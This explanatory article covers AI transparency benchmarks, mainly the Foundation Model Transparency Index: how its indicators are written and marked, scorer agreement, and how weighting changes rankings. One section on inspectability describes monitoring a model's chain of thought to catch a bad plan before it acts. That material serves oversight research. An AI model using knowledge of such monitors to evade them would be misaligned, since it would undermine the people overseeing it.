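# Transparency benchmarks for AI systems: measuring what is disclosed about technology and social effects

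## What a transparency benchmark measures

A transparency benchmark is a fixed set of criteria and a scoring procedure for comparing how much outsiders can learn about different AI systems and the organisations behind them. Most of the criteria are strict versions of ordinary questions. For example, authors, business customers and regulators all have reason to ask what data a company used to train its model.

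The most developed transparency benchmark is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team from Stanford and other universities has published since 2023. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other people build many products, such as the models behind chatbots.) The index has 100 indicators, each a criterion with a rule for earning the mark. For one indicator on training data, developers have to name the five largest sources of publicly available datasets they acquired, which is specific enough for a scorer to judge. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, which contains IBM's answers and marks for the 2025 edition, lists FineWeb, DCLM-Baseline, IBM's own crawled datasets, StarCoderData and GitHub Clean, and IBM scored 1. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta's answer was "a mix of publicly available, licensed data" along with information from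 Meta's products. Meta named no public dataset and scored 0.

The mark depends on whether IBM disclosed its datasets, not on whether it chose good ones or had a right to them. Adding the marks for all 100 indicators gives a score out of 100. A benchmark that combines many indicators into one number in this way is called an index.

Standard documents for describing AI systems came before benchmarks that score disclosure. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which describe a dataset's origin and contents. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which describe a model's properties, intended uses, test results and limits. Developers widely adopted model cards but filled them in as they liked. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of more than 32,000 cards that found the information uneven and often lacking.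 A fixed list of questions makes such gaps visible and comparable. The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, announced in October 2023, applied such a list to ten companies (Stanford HAI, *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2023). Further editions followed in 2024 and 2025. Since 2025, the EU's AI Act has also legally required documentation from developers of "general-purpose AI models", its near-equivalent of foundation models.

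Transparency benchmarks are related to technical standards, which are documents, agreed through a recognised body, that set out requirements or methods others can follow and an auditor can check. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how organisations manage AI. IBM gave an outside auditor access to its training data as part of getting certified against it. An organisation either conforms to a standard or doesn't, whereas a benchmark usually has no pass mark and only compares developers or systems with one another.

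### Transparency, openness, explainability, safety

In these benchmarks, transparency is the degree to which people outside a developer can get and use information about an AI system, how the developer made it, and its effects on the world. People often confuse transparency with three other concepts, and the scores are hard to interpret without distinguishing them.

Openness means publicly releasing the model itself, at minimum its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, keeps the weights of its Palmyra X5 model private, yet it scored 72 of 100 on the 2025 index. Only IBM scored higher, with 95, and it has advertised its 23-point lead in IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*. Meta lets people download the weights of Llama 4, but scored 31. In Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, Writer gets 0 for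 open weights but discloses the size of its training data (about 4 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of text), the computing power used in the final training run (about 1.2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations) and the cost of the model (7 to 8 million dollars). Of the 34 indicators on data, computing power and other inputs, Writer earned 24 and Meta 7. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can run Llama 4 on their own hardware, but Meta has not disclosed which public datasets it used to train the model.

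Openness and transparency tend to go together. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five developers with open weights outscored the eight without as a group, though Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, all open, landed in the bottom half. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows the gap between openness and transparency more clearly, reporting that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI calls for. However, a public consortium in Switzerland released a model's weights, data and training code together, and that openness provides much of the transparency by itself.

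Some researchers would object to separating transparency from openness. EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, responded to the first index by arguing that without weights and training data, outsiders have to take many of a developer's claims on trust. It also objected that releasing both was worth only 3 points out of 100. EleutherAI seems right about checking claims. But outsiders also ask many questions that they couldn't answer by examining the weights, such as how long a company keeps their conversations, so the distinction is worth keeping.

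Explainability is the degree to which a person can learn why a system produced a given output. IBM earned all 34 marks for inputs, but a customer could not learn from its disclosures why its Granite model gave a particular answer. Conversely, a chatbot can attach sources and a plain-language reason to each reply while its maker discloses nothing about what went into it. Researchers use the term loosely. Smith and colleagues list model cards among explainability tools, although a model card describes the model in general and not any single output.

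Safety is the quality most easily confused with transparency, because so many indicators are about risk. EleutherAI illustrates the difference with a gun seller, who does not become more transparent by handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries. One indicator covers the pay, location and protections of the people who produce training data. The developer Writer replied that, where the data came from other companies' employees, it did not know those companies' labour practices. Stanford CRFM awarded the point because the rule allows it for a developer that admits this. Writer also earned a point by disclosing that it has no access programme for researchers. Both answers inform outsiders, but neither is evidence of good conduct. A company could also run excellent safety tests and score zero because it published nothing about them.

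### Reading documents and testing systems

All the marks so far come from what developers publish or tell the scorers. This kind of benchmark, called a disclosure benchmark, needs no access to the model. Scorers read model cards, technical reports, policies and questionnaire replies, and decide whether each one answers the indicator. The method takes little enough work to cover a dozen companies, but the scorers depend on what those companies choose to write down.

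The other family consists of inspectability tests, in which researchers run the system and measure how well an observer can follow its workings. Much of the interest is in the chain of thought, the intermediate text that many current models write before answering. If that text reflects how the model reached its answer, a person or a second program can read it and catch a bad plan before the model acts on it. Whether it does has to be tested, and a developer cannot settle the question by publishing a longer document. A company meets one indicator in the 2025 index by showing end users a model's intermediate text. An inspectability test measures how much that text helps an observer.

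Developers can also disclose the results of these tests, and a benchmark can check whether they do. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) audits what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish about how far outsiders can rely on their models' written reasoning. It singles out OpenAI's system card (a longer document similar to a model card) for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reported "monitoring uplift", roughly what a monitor gains from reading the reasoning. No developer had reported this in a standard release before. The audit is a disclosure benchmark about inspectability, with five indicators. These were chosen fairly roughly, since two of the authors scored the candidates on a scale from 1 to 5 and defined only the lowest and highest scores.

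Inspectability testing is newer than disclosure scoring. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of AI, found that the standardised data needed to track explainability over time does not exist. Disclosure scores for large developers, by contrast, go back three editions.

### Companies, models, products, deployments

Transparency benchmarks also differ in whether they score companies or models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies, each through one flagship model, so Meta's score of 31 reflects how open it was about Llama 4. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Germany's federal printing company for public-sector buyers, scores 39 models, using a set of questions on transparency alongside tests of summarising, energy use and other matters. Separate model scores can help a civil servant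 choose between two models from the same supplier, while a single company score cannot.

A finished product, such as a chatbot service, may run several models, with filters and hidden instructions around them, under terms of service that one company can change. Questions about data retention or banned users make sense for a service, but much less for a set of weights that a research group released once and no longer controls. This was one of EleutherAI's main complaints about the 2023 index, in which the research model BLOOM-Z lost marks for not reporting, for instance, how many people it affected, a number that nobody connected with it could have known. Some of the people who wrote the complaint had worked on BLOOM-Z, so they had a stake, but the point holds regardless. They added that an index of service providers should be labelled as one. The 2025 edition comes close to doing this, since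 Wan and colleagues describe it as an instrument for measuring companies and leave out non-profit and academic developers because their practices differ.

The last level is the deployment, which is one system in use at one place. Two hospitals can buy the same diagnostic model, but only one may have a doctor check each result before it reaches the patient. The developer's publications won't show which one does. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) proposes 20 indicators for this level, developed with participants at a single site. Human review of the decision was the indicator most often rated essential, by 84% of participants, compared with 68% for documentation of the training data.

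### Who wants the information

The hospital example suggests that which facts are useful depends on who is asking. Smith and colleagues asked 400 people about this: 250 ordinary users of generative AI, 94 people who build with it and 56 who work on policy. The three groups wanted much the same things, above all accuracy and privacy, but differed over which disclosures would help achieve them. Users gave more weight than the others to sources and citations. Policymakers rated information on training data, reports on social impact and independent audits more highly than the other groups did.

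Business customers' needs fall somewhere in between, because they have to choose a model and then keep using it. When the survey asked builders to choose between models, the share who included at least one governance feature, such as an audit or public documentation, in their top three rose from 56% to 77%. Business customers also need to know when a supplier changes the model their product uses. Researchers have narrower and more technical needs, such as the code and prompts to rerun a developer's tests, and some measure of whether the test questions were already in the training data.

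In the same survey, 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers thought current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 28% of users. About three-quarters of builders knew of model cards, compared with about a third of users. The sample came from an online panel and the team's own acquaintances, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Respondents also reported what they believed was available, which is not always what exists. But if transparency means information people can get *and use*, a model card does little for intended readers who have never heard of it.

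The survey has no separate group for people affected by a system they never use, such as a benefits claimant whose file an algorithm has flagged. These people first need to know that the system exists. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that 58% of the countries it scores have some framework on AI transparency and explainability, but only 18% require disclosure of the government's own algorithmic systems. In a country without that requirement, a claimant may have no way of finding out that there is anything to challenge.

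### What the information is for

EleutherAI's critique includes the heading "Transparency is a Tool, not a Goal", and few people in the field would dispute it. The usual goal is accountability, which a participant in Smith and colleagues' focus group raised when talking about where personal data goes: "Who is going to hold them responsible?" For a disclosure to lead to accountability, somebody has to find it, understand it and be able to act on it, whether by changing supplier, publishing a criticism, suing or opening an investigation. A disclosure benchmark mostly checks that there is something to find.

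Wan and colleagues also defend transparency by its uses, naming better corporate governance, less harm to society and more competition. The main disagreement is over whether to add disclosures up into a total score. EleutherAI holds that a total unconnected to any particular harm or purpose makes transparency hollow and gives companies a score to maximise. The argument for a total is that readers of an index want different things. Its makers cannot know in advance which facts a journalist or a court will need, so they ask for a broad set and count what companies disclose. However, the count ignores how useful each disclosure is. On the 2025 index, a company earns one point for publishing the organisation chart of its model team, the same as for disclosing incidents in which people misused the model.

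## How indicators are chosen, written and marked

Every indicator on the Foundation Model Transparency Index is worth one point, so a company's score depends heavily on which 100 indicators the index team picked. The 2025 indicators fall into three domains. The 34 upstream indicators cover what a developer used to build the model, mostly data and computing power. The 30 model indicators cover the model itself and its release, including what the model can do and what risks the developer considered. The 36 downstream indicators cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model, what the developer forbids and how it handles incidents.

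The topics within these domains get very different numbers of points. Twelve indicators cover how the developer acquired its data, but only three cover accountability: whether anyone reviews the model before release, whether the company protects whistleblowers, and what it has promised governments.

### What an indicator looks like

Wan and colleagues define each indicator with a name, a short question, notes on what earns the point, and an example of an answer that would earn it. For "Data size", one of the simplest, the question is whether the developer discloses the size of the data it used to build the model. The notes require suitable units, such as tokens or images, and a separate figure for each type of data. One significant figure is precise enough, so "4 trillion tokens" would do. The figure must cover only the data the developer trained on, excluding data it kept for testing or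 collected but didn't use.

Writer reported using 4 trillion tokens of text for the main training run and 80 billion for fine-tuning. It also reported 20 million preference pairs (pairs of answers that show a model which one people prefer), 200 million pairs of images and text, and 15 million scanned documents. The units are suitable, the types of data are separate, and the numbers are precise enough. The labels show that the text figures cover particular stages of training, not everything Writer ever collected. Stanford CRFM gave Writer a score of 1. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google's whole answer is "We do not disclose this", which scored 0.

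### The 2025 revision

The index team used the same 100 indicators in 2023 and 2024. In the 2025 edition, 55 indicators are new, 36 are old ones that the team reworded, split or merged, and 9 are unchanged. A change in a company's total score between 2024 and 2025 therefore partly reflects the changes to the indicators.

One reason for the revision was that companies had been earning points for useless answers. The old rule on capabilities required only a "clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Wan and colleagues no longer wanted to reward a description as broad as "text generation", which is true of every language model. The new rule requires developers to list the capabilities they specifically optimised for during post-training, the later stages of training that shape how a model behaves.

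This is a much harder test, as OpenAI's answer in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows. OpenAI cited its o3 launch post, which lists coding, mathematics, science and visual perception, and said it had focused on these capabilities in training. The scorers gave 0 because OpenAI had not said which capabilities it optimised for in post-training. The same answer would probably have earned the point under the old wording.

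The team also tightened its rules on reproducibility, meaning whether outsiders can rerun a developer's tests and get the same results. Earlier editions had no clear standard, whereas a developer now has to release open-source code and prompts that reproduce all the capability results it reports. OpenAI has published two collections of test code, but they did not cover every capability test in its answer, so it scored 0 here too.

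Other changes made points easier to earn. On several topics, no company had disclosed anything in the earlier editions, so the team narrowed the questions. A developer now has to name only its five largest sources of each kind of data, and the team is lenient about how the developer identifies them. A developer that rents its computing power may not know how much electricity a training run used, and it can now earn the energy point by explaining what it doesn't know and why.

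A similar allowance applies to licensed data, where a developer can earn the point on payments by saying that its contracts forbid disclosure. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic scored 0 because it called the information proprietary without saying that a contract prevented disclosure. The difference matters because a company chooses to keep information proprietary but may have no choice if a contract forbids disclosure. However, scorers can't see the contracts, so they have to trust the company's claim.

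The team added many of the new indicators because the technology and the industry have changed. The list now covers synthetic data, which other models generate for use in training, and the protocols that let AI agents exchange messages with other software. The team also wanted to measure companies as organisations, so it added indicators on organisation charts, future plans and outside oversight.

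### Who decides what counts

Wan and colleagues wrote the new list of indicators between January and March 2025, drawing on published research and lessons from the first two editions. Outside researchers then reviewed it, as did an advisory board whose members include the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan.

Partly because of conversations with the companies, the team decided to ask for only the top five sources by volume and to accept "we don't have this information" as an answer. A good argument for this is that a question nobody answers can't distinguish one company from another. But the largest sources don't always matter most. A small collection of medical records could easily fall outside the top five, even though patients would care more about it than about another web crawl.

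Some of the team's choices favour one audience over another. Earlier editions had indicators on whether developers justify their enforcement decisions and let users appeal. The 2025 edition replaced these with indicators on how often developers enforce their rules and how the rules vary by region. The new indicators are useful to people who study enforcement, but a user who has lost an account would probably prefer the old ones. Wan and colleagues also acknowledge that some indicators may be based on a Western model of how companies deal with governments, because the whole team is based in the United States.

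People in other fields would choose different indicators. In *Weighting Openness Criteria Across Different AI Domains*, Kalra (2025) notes that musicians and artists care mainly about rights and attribution, and less about a model's code.

### Letting users choose

Another approach is to ask the people who will use or depend on a system. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, from November 2026, describes how Geneva University Hospitals did this. The researchers chose 31 people from 44 applicants: 11 health professionals, 11 people in technical, administrative, communication or research jobs, six representatives of patients and families, and three medical students. They held six one-hour workshops, with 20 to 29 people at each.

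In the first workshop, the researchers gave no definition of transparency. Participants wrote 275 comments on what they liked and disliked about AI and what they would want to know. Of the 29 people who answered the opening questionnaire, 13 had never come across the idea of AI transparency.

The second workshop turned to a list of 26 candidate indicators, which the researchers had drawn from a Swiss e-government standard, the EU's AI Act and the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Each participant sorted indicators into three groups: essential, useful but not essential, and accessory. The researchers told them to judge how relevant each one was and to ignore whether it was feasible. This stage left 18 indicators:

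| Indicator | Rated essential |
|---|---|
| Human review of an automated decision | 84% |
| The model's confidence in its answer | 68% |
| The factors that determined the answer | 68% |
| Documentation of training data | 68% |
| Being told when AI is in use | 60% |
| Explanations adapted to the audience | 60% |
| Access to a human contact | 56% |
| Independent audits | 52% |
| Clarity about the human's role | 48% |
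| Public governance | 44% |
| Easily accessible transparency information | 44% |
| Traceable audit logs | 40% |
| Concrete examples and limits | 32% |
| Reports on performance and bias | 32% |
| How the model works in general | 24% |
| Documentation of effects on society | 12% |
| Environmental impact of training | 4% |
| Environmental impact of use | 4% |

These percentages are all multiples of four, which would fit a session of 25 people. In that case, 21 people called human review essential and one person said the same of each environmental indicator. The study does not give the rule for dropping eight candidates. A low rating evidently wasn't enough to drop an indicator, since the two environmental ones stayed in.

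The researchers later restored two subjects that participants had kept raising but the list of 18 did not cover: data confidentiality and security, and patient information and consent. This is a good argument for the open-ended first workshop, because if the researchers had only asked people to rank a list, they might never have noticed what it lacked.

In the third workshop, participants considered five uses of AI, from a public chatbot that answers questions about symptoms to a system that recommends treatment. For each indicator, they rated the minimum transparency they would accept, from 1 to 10. They repeated the ratings in the fourth workshop, after a briefing of up to 20 minutes on what methods for explaining AI can and can't do. The briefing barely changed the ratings. After it, the average minimum was 6.5 for the chatbot and 7.7 for the system that recommends treatment.

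But the same panel ranked its priorities differently when the researchers used the new scale. The model's confidence came first at 8.7, then the determining factors at 8.6 and human review at 8.2. Reports on performance and bias, which only 32% had called essential, averaged 8.1, ahead of documentation of training data at 7.6. Small differences mean little with so few participants and such varied ratings, but the rise of performance and bias reports is hard to dismiss.

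The top choice, the right to have a person review a decision, also goes beyond transparency in the usual sense. It is a safeguard, and a hospital could disclose everything about its system without offering it. People who depend on a system apparently don't separate knowing about it from being able to do something about it, but the makers of disclosure benchmarks have to make that distinction.

Volunteers from one hospital can't show what patients elsewhere want, and the researchers recommend reusing their procedure rather than their results. The study still shows how much the choice of indicators depends on who draws up the list. The 2025 index has separate indicators for the energy, carbon emissions and water involved in training, while the Geneva panel ranked environmental impact last.

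### Choosing companies and gathering evidence

After settling the indicators, the index team contacted 23 companies in April 2025. Seven agreed to write reports on themselves: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer (Stanford CRFM, 2025). Each chose a flagship model in consultation with the team, based on the resources spent on it, its capabilities and its effect on society. The companies had four weeks to answer all 100 questions and could ask for two more weeks.

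The team did not want to leave out major developers that declined to take part, so it wrote the reports for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI itself, using websites, code repositories, model cards, research papers and filings with regulators. Reports that companies write themselves tend to score higher, partly because a company can add facts it has never published, which the team could not do.

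The remaining companies received no score. Two did not reply, and others, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined. One said its staff were too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. A third argued that this kind of transparency is not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers in 2025 all sell to businesses.

For the six reports it wrote itself, the team also tested whether an AI agent could gather the evidence. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 4 and had to use the same kinds of sources as the human searchers. Team members then judged, for each indicator, whether the agent and the humans had found similar information or one had found more.

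The agent did better than the people overall. On average, it missed information that people had found for 8 indicators per company, but found information that they had missed for 13. It did better on five of the six companies and equally well on Alibaba, where the agent and the people each missed information for 16 indicators.

The agent's advantage came mostly from the downstream domain, where it added information on 3 to 14 indicators per company. Facts about downstream indicators are often scattered across policy pages and help articles. On upstream indicators, the agent added information for at most one per company and missed as many as eight. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because upstream facts tend to be in a few long technical documents that need close reading.

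The agent also returned false positives, pages that looked relevant but did not answer the question. Sorting these out often took expert knowledge. The human searchers made few such mistakes and mostly erred by overlooking things. Wan and colleagues conclude that agents should support human evaluators, not replace them. This was reasonable for Claude 4 in 2025, but much more capable models have since appeared, so the agent's error rates are probably a poor guide to those of current models.

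The more lasting result is that human experts who spent weeks searching still missed relevant information on about one indicator in eight. In 2023, the team gathered the evidence for all ten companies by hand. Some companies may therefore have received zeros for information they had published, if they didn't notice the mistake and object.

### Marking a difficult answer

Scorers could mark Writer's figures for data size by checking them against a few conditions. Other indicators leave more to judgement. For "Data acquisition methods", the notes list six methods: using existing public datasets, crawling the web, using data from the developer's own products, licensing data, having people create or annotate it, and having models generate it. A seventh category covers anything else. To earn the point, a developer has to make clear which of these it uses. Four companies gave these answers:

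| Developer | Sources named in the answer | Mark | Scorers' reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Web pages from its own crawler, third parties, labelling services and contractors, users who opted in, data generated internally | 1 | Matches five of the listed methods |
| Writer | Public internet data, licensed data, data generated by models; no customer data | 1 | Matches five of the listed methods |
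| OpenAI | Public internet data, data from third-party partners, data from users, trainers and researchers | 0 | Exact methods unclear |
| Google | "Most of these" methods, followed by examples of the kinds of data | 0 | Unclear whether the description is complete |

Google's 0 is easy to justify, because a reader who learns that a company uses "most" of seven methods doesn't know which ones. Google also introduced its description with "for example", so the scorers couldn't treat it as a full list. Anthropic lost a point for similar wording on another indicator, which requires a developer to name all the methods it used to process its data. Anthropic wrote that its methods included two particular steps, and the scorers decided that "including" meant the list might be incomplete.

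The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is narrower. Anthropic was clearer because it described its crawler and separated paid contractors from users. OpenAI grouped users, trainers and researchers in one phrase, and did not make clear whether the information it "partners" with others to access is licensed. But the scorers also read Anthropic's answer generously, taking its statement that it had generated some data internally to mean synthetic data.

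The scorers were even more generous to Writer. One of the five methods they credited was having people create or annotate data, which Writer did not mention in this answer, although it described its annotators in another. Two questions later, OpenAI explained that it collects web pages with a crawler called GPTBot, which earned it a point for the crawling indicator but not for this one. Each mark is defensible, but another pair of scorers could reasonably have given OpenAI the point or refused it to Writer.

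Google's scores contain a clearer inconsistency. Google scored 0 for naming its data-processing methods, because the scorers could not tell whether it had named them all, but 1 for giving the purpose of each method. If the list may be incomplete, the scorers cannot know that Google gave a purpose for every method.

### Two scorers and a right of reply

To limit this kind of error, two members of the team marked every answer independently. With 13 companies and 100 indicators, that made 1,300 pairs of marks. The scorers agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the other 138 by discussion. Agreement was 85.2% in 2023 and 85.3% in 2024.

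These percentages somewhat overstate how consistent the scorers were, because two people marking at random would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this. It is 0 when scorers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. We calculated the following figures from the published results.

In the final results, about 41% of marks were 1. If two scorers each gave a 1 at random 41% of the time, both would give it in 0.41 × 0.41, or about 17%, of cases. Both would give 0 in 0.59 × 0.59, or about 35%. Chance agreement is therefore about 52%, and kappa is the share of the remaining 48% that the scorers achieved:

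κ = (0.894 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.78

A common rule of thumb treats a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial agreement. The true kappa is probably a little lower, at about 0.75, because the two scorers marked the answers before the companies could reply. Only about 31% of marks were 1 at that stage, which puts chance agreement at about 57%. The same calculation with the final averages gives about 0.68 for 2023 and 0.70 for 2024, so the improvement in 2025 seems to be real. The stricter rules may have helped, as may the example answers, which the team gave companies for the first time that year.

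Even the corrected figure mixes very easy cases with hard ones. OpenAI answered "Not disclosed" for 28 of the 34 upstream indicators, and two scorers would be unlikely to disagree about those. Agreement must have been lower than 89.4% on answers that called for judgement. Both scorers also came from the team that wrote the rules, so the figure doesn't show how well outside scorers would agree using only the published notes.

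After settling their differences, the scorers sent every company, including those that had not written a report, its marks and the reasons for them. Companies had a week to send a first response, and many followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. On average, they clarified, corrected or added to their answers on 18.9 indicators. Scores rose by an average of 9.71 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. The vast majority of the changes came from the companies' responses, and a few came from the team applying its rules more consistently across companies.

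Nearly a quarter of the average final score therefore came from this last stage. Some of that increase is intended, since the index is partly meant to get companies to disclose more, and replies can also correct scorers' mistakes. However, these corrections probably raise scores more often than they lower them, because companies have an incentive to dispute an undeserved 0 but not to report an undeserved 1. The companies that put the most work into replying also stood to gain the most points.

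### Yes-or-no marks and graded marks

When an indicator is marked yes or no, a developer can disclose a good deal and still score 0. One indicator covers free credits for researchers to use a model. OpenAI described two programmes, one offering up to $1,000 per researcher, with reviews every three months, and another offering up to $25,000 per software project. It scored 0 because it had not explained how it chooses among applicants or how soon they can expect a decision. Under the same rule, a developer that said it gave no credits would have earned the point.

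Several other benchmarks give partial credit, and an IEEE standard sorts transparency into levels. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) launched one of the earliest benchmarks for language models, Opening Up ChatGPT, in July 2023, and it soon covered more than 50 models. It rated each component of a system, such as its weights or training data, as open, partly open or closed. A partly open component was worth half a point.

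Dingemanse and Liesenfeld later built on this work to create the European Open Source AI Index, a public database meant to be easier to use than one enormous table. The index distinguishes four kinds of disclosure about training data. A list of sources mainly helps people check rights, the exact mixture of data helps with theoretical evaluation, the filtering method helps with replication, and the full dataset helps open-source developers. Few developers provide all four, so the index treats any one of them as satisfactory. That is realistic, but it means that a list of sources can satisfy the criterion as well as the full dataset, even though the two are very different to a researcher.

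The *Openness Index Methodology* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, uses a finer scale, with each component marked from 0 to 3. For training data, a developer gets 0 for little or no disclosure, 1 for partial detail about sources, and 2 for disclosing the full mixture and sharing a substantial part of the data. The scorers mark data for the main training run and for post-training separately, then average the two marks. A developer that named some of its sources would get some credit on this scale, but might get none under a yes-or-no rule.

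Graded scales give scorers more boundaries to disagree about, though. A scale from 0 to 3 has three, while a yes-or-no indicator has one. Some of these boundaries are also vague. For example, when Artificial Analysis marks how well a developer has described its methods, it gives 1 for disclosing the model's architecture and 2 for "limited general technical disclosure". Two careful scorers could easily disagree about which score a short technical report deserves.

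Adding up such marks also assumes that each step is worth the same. On the scale for access to weights, a closed model scores 0 if outsiders can't use it through an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model) and up to 2 if they can. Publishing the weights scores 3. A closed model can therefore get two-thirds of the marks for access to weights that nobody outside the company has seen, even though publishing them is the step that matters to most people who want open models.

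The two approaches are similar in practice. Mozilla's *Technical Readout Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* classes both the Foundation Model Transparency Index and Opening Up ChatGPT as methods that score a system on many criteria. It contrasts them with the Open Source Initiative's definition, under which a whole system either is open source or isn't. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives partial credit by dividing a subject into several narrow questions. A developer that discloses only the size of its training data gets one of the five points for the data's properties, and would get more for also disclosing the mix of languages or subjects. Dividing subjects this way seems better where scorers can write a clear rule for each question, because readers can see exactly what a developer left out.

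A benchmark can also combine many narrow questions with a simple grade. AIAL, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, assesses the summaries of training data that EU law requires developers to publish. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* uses 242 questions about each summary to give each model two letter grades. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 both received a C+ and a D+, while Mistral Large 3 received two Cs. AIAL also scores each section of a summary separately, since some readers care about only one part. For example, a photographer who wants to know whether a company crawled her website can look at the section on data sources.

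## How marks become a score, and what the scores show

To turn marks into a score, the makers of an index multiply each mark by a weight, add up the results and divide by the highest total anyone could reach:

S = 100 × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here x₁ is the mark on the first indicator, between 0 and 1, w₁ is that indicator's weight, and n is the number of indicators. On the Foundation Model Transparency Index, every weight is 1 and n is 100, so a company's score is the number of indicators it earned.

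Giving every indicator equal weight is also a choice, because subjects with more indicators then count for more. A company that goes from disclosing nothing to everything gains 12 points on data acquisition and three on accountability, so data acquisition counts four times as much. That ratio depends on how finely the index team divided each subject. If the team had split its one indicator on whistleblowers into four, accountability would count for about twice as much as it does now.

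### Giving every topic the same weight

One alternative is to average the shares of points a company earned in each topic, so that every topic counts equally. This can change which company ranks higher. Google beat Amazon by 41 to 39 on the 2025 index, but Amazon leads by about 42 to 40 in the average that Wan and colleagues also publish for the 15 largest of the 19 topics.

The two companies earned the same number of points in those 15 topics, 35 each. They tied in seven topics and differed in eight:

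| Topic | Indicators | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Release | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Impact | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Post-deployment monitoring | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Risks | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Model mitigations (safeguards added in training) | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Usage data | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Capabilities | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Google's extra points are all in topics with at least seven indicators, while most of Amazon's are in topics with four or five. When topics count equally, a point in a topic with fewer indicators is worth more, so one capabilities indicator is worth as much as three on data acquisition.

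However, the 15-topic average leaves out the four smallest topics: data processing, training methods, accountability, and a pair of indicators on the model's cost and the company's organisation chart. Google earned 6 of the 11 points on these topics and Amazon earned 4. Including them with equal weight puts Google ahead again, by about 42 to 40. The order of the two companies therefore depends on scoring decisions unrelated to what either disclosed, so a two-point lead doesn't mean much.

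### Testing whether the weights matter

Statisticians call this kind of index a composite indicator, and they usually use sensitivity analysis to find out which results depend on the weights. An analyst lists the choices that could reasonably have been different, such as the weights, the indicators included and the method of combining them, then recalculates every score under the alternatives and reports how far the scores and ranks move. A company's rank is robust if it stays third under all the alternatives, but readers can learn little from the published rank if it moves between third and ninth.

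Most of the guidance on turning marks into a score comes from rankings of countries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, prepared with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives technical guidelines for indices that rank countries on subjects such as innovation and sustainable development. In an earlier report, the Joint Research Centre (2005) compared ways of weighting and combining indicators and tested the resulting composite with sensitivity analysis. It also warned that presenting the same information differently can change the message policymakers take from it.

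The 2025 marks allow a small version of the test. The last two columns below weight topics equally, first for the 15 largest and then for all 19.

| Company | Published score | 15 topics, equal weight | 19 topics, equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 93 | 95 |
| Writer | 72 | 69 | 71 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 64 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 52 | 47 |
| Google | 41 | 40 | 42 |
| Amazon | 39 | 42 | 40 |
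| OpenAI | 35 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 33 | 35 |
| Meta | 31 | 37 | 29 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 29 | 28 |
| Mistral | 18 | 20 | 18 |
| xAI | 14 | 17 | 14 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 16 | 12 |

With all 19 topics, the order matches the published ranking, except that xAI and Midjourney no longer tie. With 15 topics, Amazon overtakes Google and Meta overtakes DeepSeek. The top four and the bottom three keep their places throughout. The ranking is therefore fairly robust to this one change, although a full analysis would try many more.

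Some companies rank above others under almost any weighting of the indicators. Anthropic earned 13 points that OpenAI did not, while OpenAI earned only two that Anthropic did not, for its bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws) and its policy on deleting data. OpenAI could overtake Anthropic only if those two indicators together counted for more than the other 13. The order of Google and Amazon depends much more on the weights, because Google has ten points that Amazon lacks and Amazon has eight that Google lacks.

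*Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* scores products on how many screening tasks each one covers. It starts by weighting the tasks equally, although it describes some as mattering more to patients than others. Testing other weights did not change its main conclusions.

According to *Ratings and Rankings*, a study of composite indicators, the makers of an index usually can't give each indicator the importance they intend just by changing the weights, because the indicators are correlated. In the 2025 marks, for example, only IBM and Writer earned points on six indicators: the computing power of the final training run, the computing power including experiments, the electricity, the water, the model's cost, and the computing power and time the finished model needs for a set task. If the index team halved the weight of one of these, the other five would still separate the same two companies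 from the other 11.

Every company published terms of use and a log of changes to its model. Those two indicators add two points to every total, so changing their weights would not alter the ranking. This is why the Joint Research Centre recommends studying how indicators relate to one another before adding them up.

### Minimum thresholds and profiles

Under any weighted average, a company can make up for silence on one topic by disclosing more on another. But a hospital, for example, may need to know about a model's risks no matter how much the developer discloses about its electricity use. An index can limit this trade-off by setting a minimum score for each topic and failing any company that misses one.

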